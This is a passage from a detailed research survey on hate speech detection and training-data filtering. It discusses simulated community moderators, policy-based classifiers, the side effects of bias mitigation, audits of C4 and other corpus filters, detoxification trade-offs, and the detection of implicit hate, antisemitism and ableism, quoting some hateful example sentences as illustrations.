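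|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 75% | 82% | 82% | 64% | 80% |
| Asian people | 22% | 40% | 54% | 39% | 68% |
| Jewish people | 35% | 50% | 46% | 47% | 75% |
| Muslims | 33% | 52% | 56% | 33% | 79% |
| Women | 45% | 43% | 59% | 28% | 71% |
| LGBTQ+ people | 43% | 41% | 59% | 0% | 77% |

The average true positive rate was 0.75 with community agents, compared with 0.42 to 0.59 for the three prompting methods. The system wrongly flagged only about 3% of harmless texts. The gap between groups was 12 points, down from 36 with step-by-step reasoning, because detection improved for every group except Black people, for whom it was already best.

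Adding community agents to the moderator raised detection for LGBTQ+ people from 0% to 77%, but the moderator alone is a poor baseline. The same model caught 43% with a plain request and 59% when it reasoned step by step. The moderator may have done so badly because it could answer "unsure" or ask for advice, which it never received. Compared with step-by-step reasoning, community agents raised detection by 18 points for LGBTQ+ people and 12 points for women.

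With only about 50 hateful texts per group, each of these rates has a margin of error of around 12 points, so the ranking of groups is uncertain. The moderator also received the name of the targeted group, which a website would have to detect first.

### Whether a simulated member can stand in for a real one

Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak argue that platforms struggle to recruit moderators from every targeted community, and that the work exposes these moderators to harmful material and can burn them out. A simulated community member would avoid both problems if its judgements resembled those of real members.

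Neither study tested this. Both measured agreement with ToxiGen's labels, which came from crowd workers, not specifically from members of the targeted groups. If Muslims recognise hostility that other annotators overlook, a persona that also recognised it would be less accurate on this test. Members of a group also disagree with each other, so a single persona cannot represent the group's view.

The personas can be stereotypes. For a post that opposed immigration, the 2025 system wrote a Catholic persona, Mrs. Ainsworth, a devout woman in a small rural town who favours stricter border controls. If the system misses hatred of immigrants when using this persona, the politics it invented for her may explain the error better than her religion does.

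The benefits may come from the background information rather than the identity. Detailed personas and community agents both add Wikipedia material, and community agents also have the system review difficult texts a second time. In the persona study, the extra material helped the white persona detect hatred of Black people more than it helped the Black persona. A fairer test would give the same articles to models with and without a persona and compare their answers with those of many real members of the group.

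### Adding a group through a written policy

Willats and colleagues at the company Contextual AI built a system that decides whether a text breaks a written policy. The system splits the policy into passages and retrieves those most relevant to the text. A language model then judges the text against these passages and explains its decision. To protect another group, a moderator adds it to the policy instead of retraining the model.

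The system's F1 score on the original HateCheck sentences was 0.988. Willats and colleagues then added Trump voters, furries and homeless people to the list of protected groups and tested 460 template sentences about each. F1 was 0.947 for Trump voters, 0.979 for furries and 0.990 for homeless people.

These scores show that the system can apply a policy to a new group, but they do not show how much the policy helps, because the researchers did not run the same model without it. OpenAI's moderation model, which did not have this policy, reached 0.970 for Trump voters when a flag in any harm category counted. The sentences were also generic apart from a few slurs, so the policy might still have to describe the stereotypes and coded insults that a group faces.

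Willats and colleagues also removed one group at a time from the policy. The system then correctly allowed at least 97% of sentences about the removed group, including those it had previously flagged as hateful. But its treatment of sentences about Trump voters changed even when that group remained in the policy.

| Policy | Missed hatred of Trump voters | Flagged harmless sentences about Trump voters |
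|---|---|---|
| Protects all three groups | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| No longer protects furries | 13.6% | 24.5% |
| No longer protects homeless people | 15.0% | 15.1% |

Detection of hatred against furries and homeless people changed by less than one point when another group lost protection. Willats and colleagues suspect that overlapping definitions or terms in the policy caused the additional errors for Trump voters. Earlier, adding a definition to Hy4's prompt had also made it miss more hatred of immigrants, whom the definition did not list. Changing one group's protection can therefore affect others, even when the model stays the same.

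### When reducing one bias worsens another

Research on stereotypes in language models has tested such side effects more systematically. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tried to reduce one kind of bias at a time and measured the effect on gender, race, religion and profession bias. They measured the probability that models assigned to stereotypical sentences and did not test hate speech detection. A model can assign stereotypical sentences a higher probability without being worse at recognising hate speech.

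The study used StereoSet, a benchmark that gives a context and three possible next sentences. After "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotypical option is that he doesn't speak English, the anti-stereotypical one is that he went to college and is a teacher, and the unrelated one is that dogs have funny tails. The stereotype score S is the percentage of cases in which the model finds the stereotype more likely than the anti-stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The coherence score C is the percentage in which it finds at least one of these two more likely than the unrelated sentence. The combined score is

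C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with C = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If mitigation reduces S to 55 and C to 75, the score falls to 67.5 even though the model is less biased. A lower combined score can therefore mean more stereotyping, less coherence or both.

Chand and colleagues tested ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. They applied four techniques:

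- *Logit steering* estimates a direction in the model's internal representations that corresponds to a bias, for example from the difference between "He is" and "She is", and removes it from one layer near the end.
- *Activation patching* removes the same direction from the last five layers.
- *BiasEdit* changes some of the model's weights so that stereotypes and anti-stereotypes become equally likely.
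- *Prompt debiasing* tells the model to avoid the bias and gives examples of neutral statements.

The 160 interventions covered every combination of four techniques, four targeted biases and ten models. Each intervention was measured once on the bias it targeted and once on each of the other three. The combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of interventions, while scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 measurements. For example, interventions against racial bias lowered the average score for race by 1.70 points and for profession by 3.20.

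BiasEdit reduced the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of cases, compared with 45% for prompts, 42.5% for activation patching and 35% for logit steering. However, its effects varied more between models than those of the other methods, and its training used StereoSet examples, which may have improved its results.

The researchers think side effects occur because language models represent race, religion, gender and profession in overlapping ways, so removing one association disturbs others. They had predicted that these effects would be inevitable, but more than two-thirds of the measurements of other biases showed no significant harm. Religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations, perhaps because StereoSet has only 78 examples about it, compared with 976 about race. With so few examples, a stereotype score near 50 has a margin of error of about 11 points.

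## Filtering prejudice out of language-model training data

The techniques that Chand and colleagues tested try to correct a language model after it has learned stereotypes. Developers can also act earlier and remove prejudiced text before training. They usually proceed as follows:

1. They collect web pages, often from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
2. A corpus filter checks each page. With a word list, a page fails if it contains any listed word. With a toxicity classifier, it fails if its score is above a cut-off that the developer has chosen.
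3. They drop the pages that fail.
4. They train the model on the rest.

A corpus filter that wrongly drops pages about a group has wider effects than a website that wrongly removes a comment, which silences one person on that site. The model learns less about the group, and every product built on the model has the same gap.

### How filter errors become gaps in the corpus

In this invented example, a developer has collected 100,000 pages about group A and 100,000 about group B, and 5% of each set are hateful. The hate speech filter flags more harmless pages about B than about A, and it misses more of the hateful pages about B.

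| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless pages before filtering | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Hateful pages before filtering | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| FPR | 2% | 20% |
| FNR | 20% | 50% |
| Harmless pages left | 93,100 | 76,000 |
| Hateful pages left | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of all pages removed | 5.9% | 21.5% |
| Hateful share of the remaining pages | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The corpus loses a fifth of its harmless pages about B, and hateful pages end up three times as common among the pages about B as among those about A. If a share p of the pages about a group is hateful before filtering, the share afterwards is

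p × FNR / [p × FNR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)]

A higher FPR makes this share larger, because over-flagging removes only harmless pages.

Audits of corpus filters mostly report the share of text about each group that a filter removes, here 5.9% for group A and 21.5% for group B. But a filter that made no mistakes would also remove 21.5% of the text about group B if 21.5% of it were hateful. A high removal rate can therefore mean that more of the text about a group is hateful, that the filter makes more mistakes on that text, or both.

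### What the C4 word list removed

Developers trained the language model T5 on the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which comes from a Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. C4's creators dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. The list was first made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except the word list. The list cut the number of pages from 395 million to 365 million, a drop of about 8%, but it removed 21% of the text. Longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word, and the dropped pages were on average more than three times as long as the others.

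Much of what the list removed was neither hateful nor pornographic. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the dropped pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics.

To compare groups, the researchers used pointwise mutual information, which for a given group is

log (share of pages mentioning the group that the list removes / share of all pages that it removes)

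A value above zero means the list removes pages mentioning the group more often than average. Terms for sexual orientations, including "heterosexual", had higher values than terms for racial and ethnic groups. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual, including several about same-sex marriage or dating. With so few pages, either figure could be off by more than ten percentage points. The remaining pages were offensive or sexual but did not necessarily attack gay people.

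The list also removed text written in some groups' dialects. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate each page's dialect. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in what the researchers call Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. One likely reason is that the list includes a reclaimed form of a racial slur.

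After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's pages were in African American English. The removal rates imply that the share was about 0.11% before the word list was applied, so the list made an already very rare dialect even rarer in the data. These figures are rough, because the model used to identify the dialect was trained on tweets and may misclassify longer web pages.

C4's blocklist of offensive words did not remove prejudice expressed without them. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". A question-answering model built on T5 showed the same preference. When asked questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver, it linked "Arab" with the negative answer more often. The researchers did not establish that the text in C4 caused the model's bias.

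### Removal by gender and origin

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages each from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. In each sample, they found about 128,000 mentions of people with Wikipedia pages and looked up each person's gender and origin. They use "post-colonial" to refer roughly to people from formerly colonised countries and to minorities such as African Americans.

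The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. The Shutterstock list was used for C4, and Hatebase is a list of slurs. Perspective, FastText and profanity-check are toxicity classifiers. The last two filters in the table keep pages that resemble Wikipedia articles or pages that Reddit users recommended, and do not check for harmful content.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
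|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Quality (Wikipedia) | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Quality (Reddit links) | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers always removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. This holds clearly for three of the five filters. But Hatebase removed mentions of post-colonial men slightly more often than mentions of Western women, and Perspective's higher rate for Western women amounts to only about four more mentions per sample.

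Part of the gap probably comes from pornography. Among the Western women in removed sentences, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common in the unfiltered text. A sentence about a pornographic actor may degrade her or only state her job, and the removal rates count both the same way.

The word lists are crude. The five most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list included "dick", which is also a man's name, and those for Hatebase included "married to". The classifiers also differed in what they flagged. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so the choice of filter largely determines what kind of text is removed.

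The quality filters removed far more text, and more mentions of men than of women, but they could not replace a toxicity filter. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful (93.5% according to the study's text). The Reddit version kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones. Flagged sentences therefore made up a larger share of the corpus after either version was applied.

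### Transgender people and world regions

In a follow-up audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters and three guard models, including Llama Guard 3. They report that these systems disproportionately flag mentions of transgender people, women and Central Americans. The Shutterstock list, for example, flagged 76.8% of sentences about transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those about cisgender (non-transgender) people.

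These percentages are shares of the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, not removal rates, so they can differ between groups even when a filter flags the same proportion of all sentences about each group. Suppose the Shutterstock list flags 2% of all sentences about each of two groups, while the other filters flag a further 2% about the first group and 0.5% about the second. The list would then account for 50% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 80% of those about the second.

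The guard models classified the same preselected sentences. Llama Guard flagged 38.1% of those about transgender people and 21.5% of those about cisgender people. The guard models' results matched those of the Shutterstock list of sexual vocabulary more closely than those of the other filters. The guard models may therefore have flagged a larger share of the sentences about transgender people because those sentences were more often sexual.

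The figures for Central America are so extreme that they probably reflect an unusual set of pages. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences and Llama Guard 95.9%, but Hatebase flagged only 0.2%. Many near-identical sentences from a few pornographic websites could produce this pattern.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged, including a sentence about a film's queer characters that contained the word "dyke". The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the filters and guard models disagreed on them, so the figure does not mean that 88.5% of all filtered text is harmless.

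The filters also missed harmful text. Of 257,210 sentences that none of the four flagged, the guard model MD-Judge marked 2,948 as toxic or harmful in how they represented people. Coverage also differs by group. Hatebase flagged sentences about transgender people less often than other sentences because its list lacks slurs against them. A developer who relied on Hatebase would remove much racist abuse but leave transphobic abuse in the corpus.

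To distinguish the removal of hatred from the removal of other speech, researchers would have to read random samples of both dropped and kept text about each group, then calculate an FPR and an FNR for each group. None of these audits did this. Dodge and colleagues came closest for gay people, but they read only pages that the list had dropped, so they could not measure how much hatred the list missed. Their dialect figures cover speech by a group but do not show how much of it was abusive. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted people mentioned in a sentence, whether or not the sentence attacked them.

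### Filters for quality, language and image descriptions

Developers also filter text for reasons unrelated to prejudice, and these filters can exclude groups too. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose pages such filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where creators describe themselves, and paired each "about" page with another page from the same site. They then applied ten filters that select for writing quality or English.

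One language detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some removed pages mixed English with other languages. Others were entirely in English but contained names of people, products or places that the detectors misclassified as another language. The difference between Asia and other continents remained after the researchers accounted for topic and page length.

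These filters do not look for abuse, so more hateful writing in one region cannot explain the results. However, the results concern writing by people from a region, and Lucy and colleagues did not study race or gender, which people seldom state on such pages. The researchers also point out that removal is not always a loss, since some authors would rather keep their work out of training data.

Filters for image data show a similar pattern. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined a filter applied to 12.8 million captioned images. The filter used CLIP, a model that estimates how well a caption matches an image, to keep the best-matching 30%. It excluded captions with terms such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" at much higher rates than captions naming other groups.

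Hong and colleagues also ran face-recognition software on a subsample and studied about 11,000 images with a single face. Faces the software classified as male outnumbered those it classified as female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The researchers call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes more of what was already scarce. Many sexually explicit images passed both this filter and an earlier one meant to remove them.

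### What models gain from filtering

The main argument for filtering is that removing toxic text from the training data makes a model generate less of it. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each, one on C4 and the others on three versions of C4 from which they had removed pages above a given Perspective score. They generated 25 continuations of each prompt with each model. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 had a Perspective score above 0.5.

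| Training data | Pages kept | No prompt | Harmless prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Cut-off 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Cut-off 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Cut-off 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

Perspective both filtered the training data and scored the models' output, which favours the models trained on filtered data. But human raters also found those models' output less toxic. The models are small and old, though the comparison is still useful because they differed mainly in their training data.

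The gains required dropping a lot of harmless text. Only 0.6% of C4's pages had a Perspective score of 0.5 or higher, but the mildest cut-off removed 15% of the pages, so at least 96% of the removed pages scored below 0.5. Stranisci and Hardmeier used a cut-off of 0.8, which removed only about one mention in a thousand. Perspective's effect on a group depends heavily on the cut-off. A low cut-off allows for much more identity-term bias, because a small increase in the score is enough to exclude a harmless page.

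Filtering can also reduce stereotypes in the model. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with a small training corpus in which 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences significantly reduced the model's measured bias and slightly lowered its general performance. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the smaller corpus alone does not explain the reduction in bias. When a language model rewrote the toxic sentences in harmless terms instead, performance rose slightly but bias fell only a little.

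Filtering is also harder to undo than training a finished model to refuse. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous ability. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models, and the largest needed about 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same level on medical text as they would have without it. If hate speech behaves the same way, filters could be very effective against it. Mistakes would also do more harm, because a large model would learn much less about a group whose harmless pages the filter removed.

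These experiments measure average toxicity, overall bias or medical ability, so they do not show whether every targeted group benefits. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) can test part of this. Its method learns from hatred based on gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, but its evaluation also covers hatred of disabled people, which was absent from that data.

### What models lose

Welbl and colleagues found that their methods for reducing toxicity made models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. A model that has seen few harmless sentences about a group is less able to write about it, even positively.

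Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured this loss in GPT-2 using perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. One method, PPLM, uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model as it generates text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

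The comparison of dialects is better controlled, because each tweet in African American English had an equivalent in white-aligned English. Before any steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. Under the strongest setting of another steering method, GeDi, it was almost 400 times as high. People who compared the models' continuations of 100 tweets also found that quality fell more for prompts in African American English.

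None of the methods that Xu and colleagues tested filters the original training corpus. The closest one further trains GPT-2 on comments labelled non-toxic. But they all depend on labelled comments in which identity terms and African American English appear too often with the toxic label. A corpus filter trained on comments like these would have the same bias, and the FastText classifier in the audits was trained on such comments.

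Models trained on filtered text may also be worse at detecting hate speech. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that removing toxic text from training data made models worse at classifying toxicity. This matters for moderation because developers build guard models from general language models. The loss could also be uneven across groups, since a word list that removes slurs against one group but not another would leave the model with fewer examples of hate speech against the first.

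### Alternatives to dropping whole pages

Developers can keep toxic text in the training data, label it and correct for it later. Stranisci and Hardmeier give the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose developers detected toxic content and used that information later in development. The model is still exposed to hateful language, but its behaviour depends on the later correction, which users may be able to bypass.

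Developers can also filter out parts of a document instead of the whole document. Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual tokens, which are words or parts of words, reduced a model's medical ability as much as dropping whole documents did, with less damage to its other abilities. The same method could exclude a slur from training while keeping the health advice or personal story around it. Stereotypes are harder to isolate than slurs because they may depend on every word in a sentence.

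Outsiders can rarely check which of these methods a company uses. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers had become less open about filtering. The reports on ten models or model families, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned no filter for harmful content. In its report on Gemini, Google said only that it had removed such content according to its own policies. The newest reports in the survey date from 2024, so they do not describe the filters behind current models.

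The developers of Dolma, an open corpus, published their filters and tested their toxicity classifier on several English dialects. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a word list also publish how often it flags text about each group. Developers could then spot large disparities before training, while they can still restore the removed pages.

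## Prejudice expressed without slurs or group names

Hate speech classifiers, like lists of slurs, tend to miss stereotypes. Implicit hate conveys hateful meaning without slurs or open insults, and some of it never names the targeted group. Commercial services miss far more of it than of open hostility. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) point out in *Latent Hatred* that such language also lets extremists deny what they meant.

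### How implicit hate gets lost

Hateful posts are rare, so researchers usually find examples by searching for words that often occur in them. This misses hateful posts that don't contain those words. ElSherief and colleagues report that 69.8% of the hateful tweets in a widely used dataset of about 25,000 tweets, collected with a list of hateful terms, contain swear words. The share is 28.2% in a random sample of posts from Gab. Some of the gap may reflect differences between the platforms, but a search for offensive words will mostly return offensive posts.

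Annotators may mislabel implicit hate that does enter a dataset. In *How toxic is antisemitism?*, Mihaljević and Steffen (2023) give an example from the data behind Perspective, a comment that referred to "occultist blood suckers" and accused Zionists of wanting a world war. The comment echoes the medieval myth that Jews kill Christians for their blood, but 54 crowd workers gave it an average toxicity rating of only 0.33. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it counts as harmless, and training teaches the classifier to give similar comments low scores.

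### What a reader needs to know

The examples below come from *Latent Hatred*, *How toxic is antisemitism?*, *ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) and *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha, 2024).

| Form | Example | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype | "They have been bred to be good at sports and entertainment" | "They" are Black people, whom racists have long described as athletic but unintelligent |
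| Insinuation | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" | The conclusion the writer leaves out, that other people make places worse |
| Code word | "Globalists", meaning Jews | The second meaning, and whether this writer intends it |
| Condescension | "Wow your fashion sense is amazing even though you can't see" | The low expectations that blind people regularly meet |
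| False praise | "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" | The remark dismisses the difficulties of autistic people and reduces them to a type |

Condescension and false praise can consist entirely of friendly words such as "brave", which lowered scores in the audit of five commercial services.

Code words are also called dog whistles, because only insiders are meant to notice them. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues collected more than 300 and found that GPT-3's ability to identify them varied widely between targeted groups. *IYKYK* (2025) notes that GPT-3 did better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle is. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) illustrates that the same word can be coded in one post and innocent in another, so a list of code words is not enough.

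In *ToxiFrench* (2025), GPT-4o-mini took a French code word for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent literally. The paper adds that an annotator who did not know the code would probably do the same. Once a code becomes public knowledge, even a simple classifier can learn it. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) therefore separates these shallow cases from implicit hate that depends on the target or the context, and criticises most detection methods for treating all implicit hate alike.

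ElSherief and colleagues examined 100 implicitly hateful tweets that a BERT classifier had missed and found coded symbols in only 15% of them. In 19%, the hateful meaning came from how two statements related, as in "I like him and he's white". Another 25% depended on how the tweet framed a person or group, 17% on idioms and 15% on irony. The researchers also added background information about people, groups and concepts from two public databases, but this did not improve detection.

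### Two datasets of implicit hate

ElSherief and colleagues built the Implicit Hate Corpus from tweets by American hate groups:

1. They took eight kinds of hate group, including white nationalist, anti-Muslim, anti-LGBT and Black separatist groups. For each kind, they chose the three accounts with the most followers and collected their tweets from 2015 to 2017, 4.7 million in all.
2. They kept tweets that contained one of the 25 words most typical of each ideology. They then dropped tweets that an existing classifier called offensive or that contained a listed slur or swear word.
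3. Three crowd workers labelled each of about 20,000 tweets as explicitly hateful, implicitly hateful or not hateful.
4. Three trained research assistants sorted the 4,909 implicitly hateful tweets into six types, such as stereotypes, irony and white grievance, which casts white people as the real victims of racism.

The labels are moderately reliable. All three crowd workers agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets, and the research assistants rejected 15% of those the crowd labelled implicitly hateful. The assistants' agreement on the types was between 0.55 and 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

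None of the eight kinds of hate group is defined by hostility to women or disabled people, so the corpus probably contains little about either group. The corpus also depends on keywords, although these are topic words rather than insults.

The best BERT model missed 36.3% of the tweets that incited violence, often by glorifying a hateful movement, and 29.6% of those about white grievance. It missed only 5.5% of the threats, but that figure may be too favourable. The dataset had just 57 implicit threats at first, and an earlier BERT model picked out some of the tweets that were added to bring the number to 666.

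Hartvigsen and colleagues had GPT-3 write sentences instead of searching for posts. For each group, they collected 20 to 50 hateful sentences and as many harmless ones, then showed GPT-3 a sample of one kind and asked for more. The ToxiGen dataset has 274,186 sentences, half of them labelled hateful, and 98.2% contain no slurs or swear words. It covers 13 groups in nearly equal numbers: Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican and Middle Eastern people, LGBTQ+ people, women, people with mental disabilities, and people with physical disabilities.

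Each sentence has the same label as the examples used to prompt GPT-3, even if GPT-3 didn't write what the researchers wanted. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 95.2% of the "harmless" labels but only 67.7% of the "hateful" ones. About 5% of the dataset comes from a second method, which steered GPT-3 towards sentences that a classifier would get wrong. For those sentences, people agreed with only 40.3% of the "hateful" labels.

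If a third of the sentences labelled hateful are harmless, a perfect classifier would appear to miss a third of the hateful sentences. Tests on the smaller, human-labelled part of ToxiGen avoid this error.

Training on ToxiGen still helped classifiers recognise implicit hate written by people. HateBERT's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.71 on SBIC, from 0.60 to 0.67 on the Implicit Hate Corpus and from 0.47 to 0.66 on DynaHate. These averages do not show whether every group benefited. The researchers also designed ToxiGen's sentences to name the targeted group, so the dataset provides little evidence about hate that names no group.

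### Coded antisemitism

Mihaljević and Steffen ran Perspective on 3,642 German posts from Telegram and Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic. Of these, 679 expressed or discussed antisemitism. About 41% of those were encoded, meaning they mentioned neither Jews nor Israel but attacked supposed elites through antisemitic stereotypes, such as that of a secret financial power behind world events.

Perspective's median identity attack score was 0.83 for explicit antisemitism and at most 0.53 for encoded antisemitism. At a toxicity threshold of 0.5, it would miss more than half of the encoded posts and about a third of the explicit ones. Replacing words for Jews with common code words lowered the scores in most cases.

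Perspective also gave statements against antisemitism higher scores than antisemitic ones. A sentence denying the Holocaust had an identity attack score of 0.07, while one calling the Holocaust unique in its contempt for humanity scored 0.93. Lowering the threshold to catch more coded posts would therefore also flag more posts that object to antisemitism.

Language models handle this distinction better, but not reliably. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17% of them antisemitic. Llama 3.1 70B did best, with an F1 score of 0.66, using a prompt with several steps, such as checking for sarcasm and deciding whether the tweet's author was spreading antisemitism or raising awareness of it.

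The researchers also read 260 tweets that all eight models got wrong. Most false positives contained offensive language or stereotypes, and most false negatives were quotations or resembled news reports. Models also flagged tweets about a baseball player whose name resembles a slur.

*The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (Wiedemann and Wehrend, 2026) tested newer models on 803 German posts from Facebook and Telegram. The table shows two pairs of older and newer models. All four models received the name of the post's author along with the text. Like the two studies above, this one used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's disputed definition of antisemitism.

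| Model | Flags that were right | Antisemitic posts found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 62% | 94% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 86% | 80% | 0.83 |
| Qwen 3 32B (2025) | 76% | 86% | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (2026) | 83% | 76% | 0.79 |

The newer models raised fewer false alarms but missed more antisemitism. Gemma missed 20% of antisemitic posts, up from 6%, and Qwen missed 24%, up from 14%. Including the author's name helped many older models recognise, for example, that a Jewish newspaper was reporting an attack rather than endorsing it. The newest models did about as well without it, so they seem better at telling from the text whether a writer reports, criticises or shares an antisemitic view.

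The true miss rates are probably higher. To find enough examples of rare kinds of antisemitism, Wiedemann and Wehrend chose many of the 803 posts from those a language model had already flagged. Posts that no model flagged could enter the sample only by random selection.

Classic stereotypes were hard to identify. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120b correctly labelled 72% of the posts about Jewish power and conspiracies, but it correctly assigned only about 38% of the 66 labels for portraying Jews or Israelis as evil, immoral or deceitful. It may have flagged some of the posts it missed under another category.

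Definitions can supply some of the missing knowledge. Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, asked GPT-4o to classify reports of antisemitic incidents. Defining each category in the prompt raised F1 for historical antisemitic symbols and tropes from 61.8% to 74.7%. The reports often state what was antisemitic about the events they describe, so the gain may be smaller on the posts themselves. The simulated community members that Gajewska and colleagues tested also improved detection of implicit hate for most groups.

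### Ableism and condescension

Phutane and colleagues compared classifiers with the people the comments target. They collected 175 ableist comments, mostly by searching for posts in which disabled people objected to something said to them. Searching this way finds condescension that a search for slurs would miss, and 113 of the 175 comments were implicit. They also collected 25 comments that were not ableist.

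The researchers ran three toxicity classifiers and four language models from 2024 on the comments. They then asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people in the United States to rate comments for toxicity and ableism on a ten-point scale. The table shows the average ratings.

| Rater | Toxicity, ableist comments | Ableism, ableist comments | Ableism, other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
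| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Perspective | 3.34 | – | – |
| Azure | 3.39 | – | – |
| OpenAI moderation | 4.03 | – | – |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

The three classifiers gave by far the lowest ratings. Their scores estimate how likely a text is to be toxic, not how much it hurts, so the difference from the human ratings is hard to interpret. But the classifiers were also poor at separating ableist comments from the others. Perspective's average toxicity score was only 1.4 points higher for the ableist comments, while the average rating from disabled people was 4.5 points higher.

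The language models' toxicity ratings were closer to those of disabled people, and did not differ significantly from them for openly hostile comments. Most of the remaining gap was in implicit comments. Disabled people rated the remark that autism is a gift 9.67 for toxicity on average, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. The compliment on a blind person's fashion sense was rated 8.40 by disabled people and 2.60 by Gemini.

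A model's average toxicity rating can be close to that of disabled people even if they disagree about which comments are worst. Of the four models, Gemini had the average rating furthest from disabled people's, but its ratings had the highest rank correlation with theirs (0.51), while GPT-4's had the lowest (0.36). Each comment had only about six or seven disabled raters, so chance also limits how high these correlations could be.

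GPT-4 and Claude gave ratings about 1.5 points or more higher when asked about ableism instead of toxicity, while disabled people's ratings barely changed. The models could evidently detect much of this prejudice but did not rate it as toxic. A site that uses a model to rate only toxicity may therefore miss comments that the same model would rate as ableist.

When asked the more specific question, however, Claude and Llama rated harmless comments as significantly more ableist than disabled people did. One comment explained that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people rated the comment 1.33 for ableism, while Llama rated it 6.0 and Claude 6.6.

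The models' explanations often lacked specific knowledge. One ableist comment said that blind people cannot have migraines triggered by light. Claude called this a misunderstanding of disability in general, while a disabled participant explained that many legally blind people have some vision.

### Sexism as protection or praise

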